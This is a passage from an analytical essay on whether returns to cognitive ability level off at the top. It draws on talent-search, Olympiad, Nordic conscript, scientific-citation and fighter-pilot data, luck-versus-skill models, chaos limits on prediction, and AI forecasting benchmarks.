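| Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) | 37% | 9% |

Within SMPY, the numbers rise at every step. But the Duke group had fewer patents than the top quarter of SMPY's ordinary top 1 percent, even though it was far more select and its members were older. This doesn't mean that returns reverse, because many of the one-in-10,000 group qualified on their verbal scores, and verbally gifted people are less likely to become engineers. When Lubinski and colleagues counted only those who had qualified in maths, the share with patents rose from 14.5 to 19 percent. The samples also differ in period and region. The gap between the two one-in-10,000 groups is about as large as the gap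 between them and less able people, so the table can't give a precise slope.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) write in *Intellectual Precocity* that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 percent, and that the differences there are meaningful. By range they mean the distance between scores, so the top 1 percent looks wide for the same reason that the richest 1 percent does.

Lubinski and colleagues also compared their 380 prodigies with 586 students who, at about 24, were in the best American graduate programmes in maths, engineering and physical science. The two groups were about equally likely to hold tenure-track posts at top-50 universities, and nearly everyone who earned over $250,000 was a former prodigy. But 26.6 percent of the graduate students had patents, compared with 14.5 percent of the prodigies. The graduate students were also very able, but they had already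 chosen science and stuck with it. A search for future inventors would therefore do better in a good engineering department than with even a very hard test at 12.

### Olympiad scores and Finnish inventors

Mathematics allows a test even further into the tail. Each year, countries send up to six teenagers each to the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is scored out of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the later careers of people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematical publications and 4.5 percent more citations. Compounded over ten points, that is roughly 30 percent more publications and 55 percent more citations. Gold medallists were about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics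 departments.

An Olympiad score reflects years of practice and a taste for mathematics as well as ability, so the return to a higher score isn't purely a return to intelligence. Opportunity also matters a lot, since contestants from poor countries published about a third less than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Still, these contestants are among the most mathematically gifted teenagers in the world, and if returns flattened anywhere in the human range, we might expect it to happen in this group.

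For invention, the best data come from the Finnish army, which tests nearly all its conscripts. Philippe Aghion and three colleagues matched those tests to patent records in *Parental Education and Invention* (2023). According to the summary in Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the share of men who became inventors rises with every increase in score, from less than 1 percent for men below the median on the visual puzzles to about 7 percent for men with the highest score. These men hadn't entered a talent search or gone to special summer courses, so Hoel's complaint about SMPY doesn't apply to them. However, the army's test can't separate the very able from the merely able, so it is weaker evidence about the extreme tail.

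In science and invention, returns to ability don't seem to stop at any level researchers have studied, though they may be modest. Wai and Brown cite a meta-analysis in which ability correlates only 0.19 with scientific achievement in the general population. That figure is probably too low, because it relies mostly on questionnaires in which people list their own achievements and leaves out gifted samples.

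### Sweden against Finland and Norway

The best evidence for flattening is about pay. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance test, taken at 18 or 19, with their earnings between 35 and 45. Overall, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. But above about €60,000 a year, the average score stayed level at 1 SD above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

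Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able men with a given income were, not the return to ability. Measuring the return means looking at how much men with a given ability earn, which can give completely different results.

Suppose ability helps men enter well-paid professions, but whether they then earn €70,000 or €300,000 depends only on luck. Suppose also that 5 percent of men of average ability get in, 20 percent of men at 1 SD above average and 50 percent of men at 2 SDs. Average earnings then rise with ability all the way up. But the men on €300,000 are no cleverer, on average, than the men on €70,000, so a graph of ability against income is flat at high incomes. If Keuschnigg and colleagues are right about Sweden, a very large salary is no better evidence of a man's intellect than a large one, but a cleverer man may still expect to earn more.

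Their result may not hold outside Sweden. Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish records, and the graphs for the two countries look very similar across the lower nine tenths of earners. In the top tenth, the Swedish line flattens while the Finnish one keeps rising. Among the top 1 percent of Finnish earners, 29 percent of men were in the highest of the army's nine ability bands. In Sweden, the share in the highest band is level from the 90th percentile of earnings and falls steeply after the 97th.

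In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found similar results in Norway and Finland, using records on more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 percent of earners scored about 1 SD higher than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores. The relation was steepest in the upper tail, whether ability was compared across levels of earnings or earnings across levels of ability.

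The economist Tyler Cowen reported this under the headline *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), which overstates it. Part of the steepening comes from plotting earnings by percentile. Most people cluster in the middle of a bell curve, so moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th covers about four times as many SDs as moving from the 50th to the 60th. A straight-line relation between ability and earnings will therefore appear to steepen at the top.

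In Terviö's figures, Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings are, on average, at about the 60th percentile of ability. Those at the 90th percentile of earnings average the 68th, and the top 1 percent of earners average the 80th. If earnings and ability both followed bell curves and had a straight-line relation with a correlation of 0.43, the three averages would be 60, 66 and 80. So the relation looks straight at the top of the Finnish distribution, which is good evidence that it doesn't flatten there, but not that it gets steeper.

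By the same calculation, with a correlation of 0.43, the top 1 percent of earners should average about 1.15 SDs above the mean in ability. The Swedish figure of about 1 SD is therefore not very surprising, though it sounds low for the best-paid men in the country. It is more surprising that men who earn a good deal less score just as well.

### Why the countries might differ

Terviö went through the obvious explanations for the conflict, and none of them works very well.

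Age can't be the answer, because he measured earnings over the same years of life as the Swedish team. When he stopped at 40 instead of 45, the shape barely changed. (Both studies end before most people reach the peak of their careers, so neither covers many chief executives at their best-paid.)

The Swedish study used wages, while Terviö added income from running a business, but leaving business income out of the Finnish figures made little difference. Owners in either country may take their money as dividends or let it grow inside the firm, and neither study would count it. If clever Swedes did this much more than clever Finns, that could flatten the Swedish line, but nobody has shown that they do.

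Finland's statistics office also replaces every wage in the top 1 percent with the median of that group. This hides the differences among the best-paid men and would, if anything, make the Finnish line flatter, which makes the puzzle harder to explain. Terviö also can't see whether the line bends *within* the top 1 percent.

A test that is too easy could create a false plateau, since very able men would all get the same score. The Swedish team used a nine-band scale that puts roughly the top 4 percent of men in one band. But Terviö found the same shape with both that kind of scale and a much finer one.

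Chance isn't a good explanation either. With 59,000 men, the Swedish study has about 590 in each percentile of earnings, enough to estimate each group's average ability to within about 0.1 SD. That might leave some doubt about a slight dip in the top 1 percent, but not about a plateau across the whole top tenth.

Terviö's remaining suggestion is that effort on the test differed. Swedes took the test before their service began, and Finns took it in the first weeks of service. If future high earners in Sweden were unusually likely not to try hard, their scores would understate their ability. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. He also considers that the two economies might really work differently at the top, but admits he can't think of a mechanism.

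The Finnish data show fairly clearly how much men of a given ability earn, which is what matters for returns. Their earnings percentile rises in almost a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster above that. In euros the rise at the top is sharper, because high incomes are so spread out. SMPY suggests that the rise continues within the top 1 percent of ability, at least for the chance of a high income. The strongest evidence for a plateau in income comes from one country and concerns the ability of people at a given income, which doesn't measure returns.

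### Power over other people

These findings make premise 1 of the reply, that returns to ability among humans look weak, less secure than both sides tend to assume. But the premise matters mainly for power over other people, which none of these studies measures. Someone can have a patent, a professorship or a high salary without having such power.

The Swedish study comes closest, because it also ranked occupations by prestige. Differences in prestige among occupations such as accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University's (2023) summary of the results. But prestige is how highly people regard a job, and an accountant or a doctor may have a prestigious job without having authority over anyone.

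*Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* examines powerful people, including 100 senators, 441 members of the House of Representatives, 500 chief executives and the 86 men and women whom *Forbes* had named as the world's most powerful. The researchers estimated their ability from the average test scores of the colleges they had attended. This is a rough proxy, since colleges may admit some students for other reasons, such as family connections. More importantly, the researchers started from people who had already succeeded, so their data can show how able the powerful are, but not how much each extra point raises an able person's chances of power.

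The Finnish army also gives its conscripts a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions, which scores traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. These traits sound closer to what Patel thinks brings power. Terviö found that the personality scores rise with earnings in nearly the same way as cognitive ability does, right up to the highest earnings. The scores correlate 0.41 with cognitive ability, so cleverer conscripts tended to be more confident and keener to lead, though many were not.

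Even Barak and Edelman's averages for Swedish politicians and chief executives can't show whether the gains in power from a higher IQ flatten among the most able. The earlier estimate of how much a high IQ raises a man's chance of running a large firm was based on the assumption that executives' scores follow a bell curve. Under that assumption the chance has to rise with every point, so the estimate isn't evidence that it really does. A proper test would count how many of the men at each score went on to hold high office or run a large firm, and the Nordic armies' records are detailed enough for this.

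## Exceptional individuals in science, invention and war

Army records and talent searches cover thousands of able people, but hardly anyone like Einstein, Edison or Napoleon. Such people achieved vastly more than others whose brains were presumably only a little worse, which may mean that a small difference in intelligence can make a large difference in achievement. Their example doesn't prove this, because luck can also put one person far ahead of the rest, and so can early success that attracts money and attention.

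### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases account for a large share of the total. Height isn't heavy-tailed. The tallest 1 percent of American men average about 6'5", so if all American men lay head to toe, the tallest 1 percent would make up about 1.1 percent of the line.

Now suppose that each standard deviation (SD) above the median multiplies a scientist's output by about 2.7 instead of adding a fixed amount. Someone 2 SDs above the median then publishes about 7.4 times as much as the median scientist. This distribution is called log-normal because the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The top 1 percent of scientists would write about 9 percent of all papers.

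Alfred Lotka found an even more unequal pattern in 1926. The number of authors who publish *n* papers in a field is roughly proportional to 1/n², so for every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Later research found that the exponent varies between disciplines. With an exponent of 2, the most prolific 1 percent of authors write about 19 percent of the papers if nobody writes more than 100, and 38 percent if the limit is 1,000, so their share depends heavily on the few who write the most.

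Lotka's law is a power law, and power laws are hard to tell apart from log-normal distributions, as 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out. The two distributions differ most at the extreme top, where there are the fewest people to count. For this section, the exact shape of the distribution matters less than what produces it.

### Shockley's hurdles

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later took up eugenics, proposed an explanation in 1957. He had counted the papers and patents of researchers in his own laboratory and many others, and both counts followed log-normal distributions. The ecologist Brian McGill describes Shockley's paper in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*.

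Shockley thought of publishing a paper as a series of hurdles. A scientist has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper, and persist with any changes the journal wants. If output depends on the product of these eight abilities, a scientist who is 50 percent better than average at all of them publishes about 25 times as much as the average scientist (1.5⁸). Being 10 percent better at all eight more than doubles output. If the abilities added instead of multiplying, being 50 percent better at each would raise output by only 50 percent.

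However, hardly anyone is that good at all eight abilities if they are unrelated. One of McGill's readers calculated that only 0.4 percent of scientists would be above average at all of them. Each ability would also account for just an eighth of the variance in output (on a logarithmic scale), a correlation of about 0.35. So if intelligence contributed to only one of the abilities, it would predict output rather weakly, even though scientists could differ enormously in output.

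If intelligence helps with most of the hurdles, small differences in intelligence become large differences in output. It plausibly helps with finding problems and recognising results, but submitting the paper and dealing with the journal seem to depend more on persistence.

Weaknesses multiply too. A scientist who is 50 percent better than average at seven hurdles, but only a tenth as good as average at the eighth, publishes 1.7 times as much as average instead of 17 times. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on multi-step processes, adds that improving several steps turns the remaining ones into a severe bottleneck. A superhuman theorist who had to wait for ordinary experiments would have this problem.

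There is also a limit to how much better anyone can be at a hurdle, since a person who already clears it 80 percent of the time can't clear it 50 percent more often. The physicist Clarence Zener thought such limits were essential, and his version of the model gives every factor a maximum (Zener 1970). Eight factors also didn't seem necessary to explain Shockley's publication records. Zener (1968) found that three were enough, and being 50 percent better at each of the three multiplies output by only 3.4.

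Shockley noticed that researchers' salaries vary less than their output. The best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 percent more than the average one while producing ten times as much. If so, the modest rise in income with IQ, the usual evidence for premise 1, understates how much research output rises with IQ.

### Cumulative advantage

Several of McGill's readers suggested a different explanation, cumulative advantage, also called the Matthew effect. Scientists who get credit early attract grants and collaborators, which help them publish more and get more credit. McGill concedes that this may be right, but he hopes it isn't, because he finds the hurdles explanation more useful and less depressing.

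Cumulative advantage can create great inequality between people of equal ability. Suppose two scientists start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the number she already has. In the long run, every split of the citations is equally likely, so there is a 20 percent chance that one scientist will have more than nine times as many as the other. If a coin toss decided each citation, they would almost certainly end up with nearly equal shares.

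Mikhail Simkin explains how this could happen to papers by imagining that scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. A paper that already appears in many reference lists gets copied more often, so it soon appears in even more.

### Luck and ability in a scientist's career

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

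Sinatra's team found that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper early or midway through their career, but changes in how many papers they publish from year to year fully explain this. When the team shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the timing of the most-cited papers looked the same.

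This might suggest that every paper is a lottery ticket and that successful scientists simply buy more tickets. But in that case a scientist's other papers would tell us nothing about the best one, and in fact physicists with very highly cited papers tended to have well-cited papers in general. The team therefore gave each scientist a constant factor, Q, and each paper a random potential, *p*:

*citations = Q × p*

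On a logarithmic scale, the variance of *p* is 0.93 and the variance of Q is 0.21. So Q accounts for about 18 percent of the variance in the success of a single paper, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. A scientist 1 SD above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations for the same idea, whereas 1 SD of luck multiplies citations by 2.6.

Luck matters much less over a whole career, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With 30 papers, Q accounts for almost 90 percent of the variance in scientists' average citations (again on a logarithmic scale). A scientist's career average can therefore be predictable even when the success of their best paper is not.

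Q also affects how much a scientist gains from writing more papers. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. With a Q of 10, the best of 100 papers should get about 250 citations. Doubling the number of papers adds about seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

Q stayed roughly constant through most careers, and it identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or number of papers did. But we don't know what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect a scientist's education, institution or field as well as ability, and that their mathematics would be the same either way. The physicists they studied had also been through decades of academic selection, which probably narrowed the range of Q. Lasting differences between people may matter more among everyone who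 starts a doctorate than they did among these physicists.

In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin replies that an upgraded version of his copying model could explain the results without talent. This is a fair objection to equating Q with ability. However, if fame after a breakthrough drew readers to everything a scientist wrote next, later papers should get more citations than earlier ones, and Sinatra's team found no such rise. Their finding is still consistent with a lasting advantage from before the first paper, such as a famous supervisor.

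*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes that a person's Q is not constant and rises for a while, which would be odd if Q were mainly something as stable as IQ. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the original model to other creative fields and finds that some people's biggest hits came from a very lucky *p*, without an especially high Q.

### When a star scientist dies

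Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly. After the deaths, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The stars must have been providing something more than their reputation, although it could have been access to money or journals as well as ideas.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived on. After a death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the deceased published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, this increase fully offset the decline. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and the increase was greatest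 among the most highly cited papers.

Azoulay's team found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. Without the star, other people might have done some of the same work, so a star's share of a field's important work can exaggerate what the field would lose without them. But the counts leave out the star's own papers, so they can't show that a field is better off without its star. The pattern also may not apply outside the life sciences.

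### Inventors

Shockley found that patents are about as unequally spread as papers, and their value is even more unequal. One research group of about 75 people produced some 10,000 casual ideas in a decade. About 1,000 became written invention memos, 100 became patent applications, ten had commercial significance, and one changed an industry.

Even if all 75 were equally able and each invention had one inventor, at least 65 would have finished the decade without a commercially significant invention, and only one could have changed an industry. Counting successes therefore can't show how much the most successful inventor owed to ability. The Finnish conscripts are better evidence because the army tested them before they had invented anything. The share who later became inventors rose with every increase in score.

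### Fighter pilots

Wins and losses are clearer in war than in science. Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues (2022), in *Killer Incentives*, collected the records of more than 5,000 German fighter pilots of the Second World War, who shot down about 55,000 aircraft. The best 1 percent scored 15 percent of the victories, or about 170 each, and the best 5 percent scored 43 percent. The data exclude the majority of pilots, who never claimed a victory, so the real concentration was higher.

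Identical pilots would also have had unequal scores, because some would have lived longer by chance. If all had scored at the same steady rate and faced the same constant risk of death, the best 1 percent would have had about 5.5 percent of the victories and the best 5 percent about 20 percent. The actual shares are more than twice as large. Ager and colleagues conclude that luck played a large role, but that differences in skill are also needed to explain the inequality.

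Opportunity must also explain some of it. Heinz Knoke, an ace with 33 victories, moved in 1942 from a unit that fought mainly in the East to one in the West. He wrote in his diary that two of his old comrades had each shot down more than 100 Russian planes, and that he was sorry not to have stayed.

Motivation must also explain some of the differences in pilots' victory counts. When the armed forces' daily bulletin praised a pilot, those who had once served in his squadron went from 0.7 victories a month to 1.4, and their monthly death rate rose from 2.7 to 4.1 percent. They were flying more combat missions and taking more risks, and had not suddenly become twice as skilful.

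In *Theory of aces: high score by skill or luck?*, Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that the top German pilots of the First World War owed their scores mostly to luck. The records list 6,759 victories and 810 defeats, where a defeat means that the pilot was killed or captured. Pilots therefore lost about 10.7 percent of the fights with a recorded result. At that rate, the chance of winning 80 in a row, as Manfred von Richthofen did, is about 1 in 8,500. But there were 2,894 pilots, so the chance that at least one would do it was 29 percent.

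The pilots differed in skill. They lost about 25 percent of first fights, 7 percent of fifth fights, and roughly 3 percent once they had survived about ten. Either the weaker pilots died early or the survivors learned, and the records don't show which. Assuming no learning, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that Richthofen's true defeat rate was most likely 2.5 percent, and that about 27 percent of pilots were at least as good.

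Skill could still have made a substantial difference. The table shows what would happen to pilots with different defeat rates if they all fought until they lost.

| Defeat rate per fight | Average victories before defeat | Chance of 80 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 24.7% (average in first fights) | 3 | 1 in 7 billion |
| 10.7% (average over all fights) | 8 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 2.5% (estimate for Richthofen) | 39 | 1 in 8 |

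On these figures, a pilot of Richthofen's skill could expect 13 times as many victories as one with the average newcomer's defeat rate, though luck decided which of the many good pilots became the most famous. If every pilot in the best 27 percent had kept fighting until he lost, about 100 of them should have reached 80 victories. Many pilots joined near the end of the war, and more than 800 never scored a victory and never got hit.

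The estimate of Richthofen's rank is also uncertain. He lost one fight in 81, which on its own suggests a defeat rate of 1.2 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method sensibly adjusts this rate towards those of the other pilots. But a pilot with a true defeat rate of 1 percent would be only about a third more likely to produce Richthofen's record than one with a rate of 2.5 percent. Defeat rates also don't measure how quickly a pilot finds and shoots down opponents.

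The Matthew effect also occurred among pilots. When two men claimed the same aircraft, higher rank or a higher score sometimes helped decide who got the credit, though Simkin and Roychowdhury have no evidence that this was common. In their earlier paper, *Theory of Aces: Fame by chance or merit?*, they counted the web pages that mentioned each of 392 German aces and found that fame grew exponentially with victories. Someone who judged the pilots by their fame would therefore greatly overestimate how much they differed in achievement, let alone in skill.

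### Rating generals

Generals are closer than pilots to what people have in mind when they worry about power, but they are much harder to rate. Simkin and Roychowdhury retell a conversation from the Manhattan Project in which Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves what made a general great. Groves answered that a great general had won five battles in a row, and guessed that about three generals in every hundred had done it. Fermi called this "mathematical probability, not genius," because if each battle is a coin toss, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, will win five in a row.

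Fermi's calculation shows that luck could account for Groves's great generals, but not that it did. Suppose half of all generals win 60 percent of their battles and the other half win 40 percent. Then 4.4 percent will win their first five, which is hard to distinguish from a guess of three in a hundred. Yet 88 percent of those winners will come from the better half, so five straight victories would be good evidence of skill.

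A serious rating of generals would have to account for the size and quality of their armies, and even that wouldn't be enough. Generals who have won before may get better troops, which is another case of cumulative advantage, and cautious generals may fight only when they expect to win. Few fight enough battles for luck to even out, and governments tend to dismiss those who lose early. A long winning record is therefore weak evidence of how much the general's own mind contributed.

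### What geniuses can be evidence for

If premise 3 is right, humans span only a small part of the scale of possible ability. In that case, if some scientists produce ten times as much as others because they are more able, a small difference in ability multiplies output tenfold, and premise 1 is wrong about science. But if the gap comes from luck or cumulative advantage, it could exist even if extra ability added almost nothing to output.

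Success in science seems to depend on both ability and luck, and people easily overestimate the role of ability in a famous discovery. In the model from Sinatra's team, a scientist whose paper receives 50 times the typical number of citations has an expected Q, the model's measure of ability, only about twice the typical value. Luck accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. People identify geniuses by their success, so any list of geniuses will be full of people who were lucky as well as able. Whole careers are better evidence of ability than single successes, but they also reflect the benefits of good schools, well-funded laboratories and a head start.

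Defenders of the reply also have a consistency problem. If all humans are so alike that physicists who don't run the world are poor evidence about superintelligence, then Einstein, who was also human, is poor evidence too.

Selection on ability partly excuses treating the two cases differently. It weakens correlations, so a strong link between ability and achievement in a highly selected group is more informative than a weak one. Olympiad contestants' scores predicted their later success in mathematics, so a defender can argue from them that returns to ability are still substantial near the top of the *human* range.

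That excuse applies only within the human range. Returns could rise steeply up to Einstein's level and flatten soon afterwards, or rise slowly among humans and jump later. A defender who uses Einstein as evidence about superintelligence needs a separate reason to think the rise continues, such as evidence that the best human scientists are still far from the maximum at most of Shockley's hurdles.

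## Skill, chance and unpredictability

Luck weakens the correlation between ability and success among humans. It may also limit what any mind can achieve, even one far above the human range.

### Splitting results into skill and luck

When skill and luck are independent, the variance of results (the square of their SD) is the sum of two parts:

*variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck*

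Suppose every team in a league plays 16 matches, and the number of wins per team has an SD of 3, so the variance is 9. If each match were a coin toss, the variance would be 16 × 0.25 = 4. Differences in skill account for the other 5, which is about 56 percent of the total. The correlation between skill and wins is the square root of that, or 0.75. (This slightly overstates luck, because a match between a strong team and a weak one is less random than a coin toss.)

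If the same teams play 64 matches with no change in ability, a better team's extra wins quadruple, so the variance due to skill rises sixteenfold to 80. The variance due to luck only quadruples, to 16, so skill's share of the total rises to 83 percent.

The formula fails if early wins bring in money and better players, because lucky teams then become good ones. This cumulative advantage makes skill and luck correlated, so the total variance includes an extra term for their covariance.

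### The paradox of skill

If the weaker teams in the 16-match league instead catch up until the SD of skill halves, the variance of skill drops from 5 to 1.25. Luck still contributes 4, so skill accounts for only 24 percent of the variance in wins. Luck's share rises even if every team now plays better than any team did before. Sports analysts call this the paradox of skill.

This is another example of restriction of range. If the correlation is 0.75 in the full population and selection halves the standard deviation of the predictor (u = 0.5), the formula for direct selection gives a correlation of 0.49 in the selected group. The predictor then explains 24% of the variance in that group.

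Professional leagues narrow differences in ability on purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that salary caps and draft systems exist to keep teams equal, since nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Competition can do the same without such rules. *A normative theory of luck*, a review of models of chance and merit, describes a 1977 model by the organisation theorist James March in which selection leaves only highly skilled people, so the most successful of them are mostly the luckiest.

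Parties discard weaker campaigners long before the last round of a presidential race, so the two who remain may be similar enough in skill for a badly timed scandal to decide between them. A close result doesn't show how a far more skilled campaigner would do.

### Long matches and short ones

Chess players have an exact way to describe what a large gap in skill is worth. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

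*expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

Here *d* is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The stronger player's expected score is 0.5 with no lead, 0.76 with a lead of 200 points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

Games differ in how far one player's rating can exceed another's. In a game of pure chance, everyone's true rating would be the same. Backgammon has dice and poker has a shuffled deck, so even a perfect player would often lose a short match to a competent one. If a perfect backgammon player won 60 percent of single games against a good one, the lead would be only about 70 Elo points, but the perfect player would almost certainly win a long enough match. The table gives the chance of winning a whole match, ignoring draws.

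| Chance of winning one game | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 55% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 91% (a 400-point lead) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A poker professional can lose money all evening and still be nearly certain to profit over a year.

People mostly win political power through a small number of contests. A politician may fight half a dozen elections, and a single defeat can end a career, as it did for many fighter aces. Luck would therefore have a large effect on who holds power even if skill were a considerable advantage in every contest.

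### Eight histories of the same songs

Political success also depends on people's opinions of a candidate, which depend partly on what they believe others think. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much luck this adds. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

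Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to eight worlds, all starting with zero downloads, and so repeated the same process eight times. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In the second, visitors who could see the counts got a list with the most popular song at the top.

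In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

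Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". That is slightly too strong, because the experiment shows only that knowing the songs and the kind of audience isn't enough to predict success. Someone who watched the first few hundred downloads could presumably have made a much better guess about the rest. Still, a talent scout has to choose before the downloads start. Salganik and colleagues also suspect that social influence is far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics.

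### When the top performers are less able than the runners-up

At the extreme top, luck can reverse the relation between ability and success. Suppose 1,000 able, cautious investors beat the market by 1 point on average, with an SD of 1. Another 1,000 less able investors match the market on average, but they gamble, so their results have an SD of 3. About 500 of the cautious investors and 370 of the gamblers will beat the market by more than 1 point. About 48 gamblers, but probably none of the cautious investors, will beat it by more than 5 points.

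*A normative theory of luck* attributes this account of lucky risk-takers to a second model by March, from 1991. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who are often associated with the account, argued in 2012 from circumstances instead. They argue that exceptional success tends to occur where early success brings more success, as it did with the download counts. Early luck can outweigh merit there, so the most successful people may be less able than those some way behind them. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) reach a related result without risk-taking or delayed effects. In their model, the average skill of the survivors of selection can rise at first and later fall.

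The best-paid 1 percent of Swedish men scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay, which would fit these models. The Finnish and Norwegian results don't fit them, so the reversal can happen but isn't a general rule.

Chance affects the argument about Stalin and the physicists. If supreme power usually goes to people who took enormous gambles and survived, we should expect rulers to have fairly ordinary intellects. But in the investment example, ability is worth a full point to everyone who has it, and a list of the top 48 investors would not show this at all.

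### Chaos and irreducible error

So far, "luck" has meant everything that the competitors' skill doesn't explain. Some of it may be ignorance that a better mind could remove. Irreducible error is the part that no predictor could remove, however able.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814 that there might be none. An intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, answer him with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Perfect knowledge of the present might give perfect knowledge of the future, but *nearly* perfect knowledge gives useful forecasts only for a while:

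*length of useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)*

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its initial size. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Measuring the present twice as accurately adds one day. Reaching 20 days requires measurements about 1,000 times as accurate, and reaching 30 days requires about a million times. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Quantum uncertainty also limits how small the initial error can be. In their account, weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

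The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. In some systems, though, the statistics change unpredictably too.

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If the whole brain does too, even a superintelligence couldn't always predict how a person would respond to what it said, and precise long-term manipulation would be harder. They admit that no one yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

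Proving that a ceiling exists doesn't show how far below it humans are. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts for the next few days have improved along what looks like a straight line. They guess that exponentially more computing power has gone into an exponentially harder problem.

So the earlier forecasts were not at the limit, and even one extra day's warning of a storm could save many lives. But foreseeing a storm a month ahead would require a vastly larger improvement. We also can't tell from the trend how close today's forecasts are to the limit.

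### AI against expert forecasters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did, think irreducible error is high in many fields and that people are already near the limit of accuracy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they therefore predict that AI will be unable to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

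The human benchmark for AI forecasters is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's word for someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events. ForecastBench, a project of Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute, scores humans and AI systems on a common scale. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that perfect foresight would score 100 and giving every event a 50 percent chance would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to everything that then happened and a 31.1 percent chance to everything that didn't.

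The Forecasting Research Institute announced this result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines several models' estimates. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November, so the result came slightly early.

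The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AIs answered different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the human side a frozen baseline. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair.)

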